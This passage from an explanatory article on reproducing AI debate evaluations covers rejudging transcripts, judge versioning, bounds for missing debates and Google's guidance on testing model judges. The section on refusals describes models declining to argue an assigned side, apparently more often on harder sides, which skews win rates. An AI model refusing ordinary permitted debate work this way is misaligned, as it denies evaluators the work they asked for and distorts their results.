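| Judge the transcripts again | Transcripts, judge prompts and settings, a judge | Misread verdicts, noise, dependence on one judge | Only the judge matters, and a changed judge is a new judge |
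| Rerun the debates | Motions, all prompts and settings, all the models | Whether the result holds for new speeches | A change to any debater or judge makes it a different experiment |

The easiest check is to recompute the result from released data. With LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the Arena leaderboards, anyone can download a released set of votes and fit a Bradley-Terry ranking in a few lines of code. *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik, tests nine ways to reduce bias in judges of written answers and releases the result for every item. Recomputing catches errors like the one in Moniri and colleagues' summary table. The JudgeArena paper also has an error, giving the average rank of Olmo-3-7B-Think as 2.111 in a table and 2.222 in the text, and the saved results would show which is right.

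An outsider who judges the transcripts again will rarely reproduce every verdict. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* reports that identical judge evaluations of a student chatbot weren't repeatable with models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The outsider therefore needs to know how much disagreement is normal. If the original judge read 200 transcripts twice and gave different verdicts on 5% of them, a 6% difference between the outsider's reading and the first is unremarkable. A 15% difference suggests that the model, the prompt or a setting has changed.

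A record needs to identify each model's version as well as its name. The first release of m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual benchmark in JudgeArena, originally used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as its judge, and the second used the May 2024 version. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which also judged Cao and Zhao's main tournament. Once it is gone, nobody can rerun the judging with it, but other judges can still read any surviving transcripts. If a debater is no longer available, the saved transcripts are the only remaining evidence of how it argued.

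To detect a change in the judge during the experiment, the evaluator can have it score the same 50 transcripts at the start and at the end. Holding the debates in random order also helps. If all of X's debates came before an update that made the judge stricter, and all of Z's came after it, the update could make Z look like a weaker debater.

A downloadable judge remains available as long as someone keeps a copy, but the way it runs can still change. Lushtaku and colleagues' main judge, Gemma 4 31B, is downloadable, yet they used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' servers, where the evaluator doesn't control the software or numerical precision. They claim in an appendix that JudgeArena's metadata are enough to fully reconstruct any evaluation. They are more accurate in the limitations section, where they acknowledge that hosted models change and that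 graphics processors don't always produce the same output twice.

A rerun produces new speeches, so a different winner in a few debates doesn't refute the original result. The outsider should compare the overall scores and their intervals instead.

### Refusals and missing debates

Debates go missing from an evaluation when a service fails or a model refuses to argue its assigned side. If the reasons they are missing have nothing to do with who would have won, the result is less precise but doesn't favour either debater. Refusals can favour a debater, because a model may refuse mostly on the sides that are hardest to defend.

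Suppose models X and Y are equally good and debate each of 50 motions twice, swapping sides. The model with the easier side wins 75% of the time. X refuses to argue the harder side of 20 motions. It would have won five of those 20 debates.

| What the evaluator does | X's wins | Debates counted | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the refused debates | 45 | 80 | 56% |
| Drops both debates on those motions | 30 | 60 | 50% |
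| Counts refusals as losses | 45 | 100 | 45% |

Dropping only the debates X refused rewards it for refusing, because its debates on the easier side still count. Dropping both debates on a refused motion restores the balance, but the result covers only motions that X argued from both sides. Counting refusals as losses makes sense if the test is meant to measure how well a model argues any side it is assigned, and if the evaluator announced the rule beforehand.

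When nobody knows how the missing debates would have ended, the evaluator can give them all to Y and then all to X. If X won $w$ of $n$ planned debates and $m$ are missing, then

$$\frac{w}{n} \le \text{X's share} \le \frac{w+m}{n}.$$

Here the range is 45% to 65%, so the results can't show which debater is better. In JudgeArena's sample run of 30 comparisons, one model won three, lost 23 and tied two, and two results are missing. The reported win rate of 0.143 (4/28) counts each tie as half a win and ignores the missing results. Counting those two as losses gives 13% and counting them as wins gives 20%, so the model clearly does worse than its opponent either way.

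The same method works for a claim of bias, but the range widens quickly as verdicts go missing. If F's judge and the other judges were each missing 4% of their verdicts, the 9-point lift in the invented test of family F could be anywhere from about 4.6 to 12.6 points, before allowing for chance.

For a ranking, the evaluator can count each debater's missing debates first as losses and then as wins, refit the ratings each time, and report the range of places. A few results can change the winner. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first in a Chatbot Arena ranking by removing nine of 49,938 verdicts from model judges. On MT-Bench they had to remove 92 of 3,355. Losing nine verdicts at random would rarely matter, because the researchers searched for the most influential ones,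 but debates lost to refusals aren't lost at random.

These are worst-case bounds, and the records can narrow them. Raw replies may contain a clear verdict that the software missed. The evaluator can also retry technical failures, as long as every debater gets the same number of attempts.

### Google's guidance and current debate benchmarks

Google's guidance of October 2026 is mostly about testing the judge. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three parts:

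- Have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Google treats large swings as a sign that the scoring instructions are ambiguous, though in a debate they may only mean that the contest was close.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.
- Use several judges. Each can score a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models should assess the same output.

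Correcting for chance matters most when a judge labels single answers right or wrong, as in Elasky and colleagues' debates. AICET's judges recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If 90% of the items were valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time but have a kappa of only about 0.25.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a separate Google guide, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61, which is probably unrealistic for close contests between good answers. No judge in JudgeArena's English test scored above 0.17 against human votes, and the researchers reached only 0.2 when they labelled 200 items. Debate evaluators should first measure how well people agree with each other, then compare the judge's agreement with people to that level.

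Looking for consensus between models, as Google advises, won't reveal mistakes that the models share. As Lagonsin reports it, the guidance lists no records to keep. But *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* says that Google's own evaluation service will store every file from an experiment so that users can audit their runs.

Current debate benchmarks meet different parts of these requirements. Moniri and colleagues print their verdicts, so an outsider can recount them, but nobody can judge the debates again without the transcripts. Cao and Zhao plan to release their debates, which would let new judges read them. The release would be more useful if it marked the verdicts that the software awarded to Pro by default. Mazur follows the advice to use panels of several models, but an outsider can't recompute the ratings from worked examples alone. D3's published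 code and prompts let others rerun it with GPT-4-Turbo while that model remains available, or with a different model.

Full records would take very little storage. JudgeArena's table for 30 comparisons takes 155 kilobytes. At that rate, the 4,800 verdicts in the proposed four-family experiment would need about 25 megabytes, or 250 megabytes if each debate took ten times as much space as a comparison.
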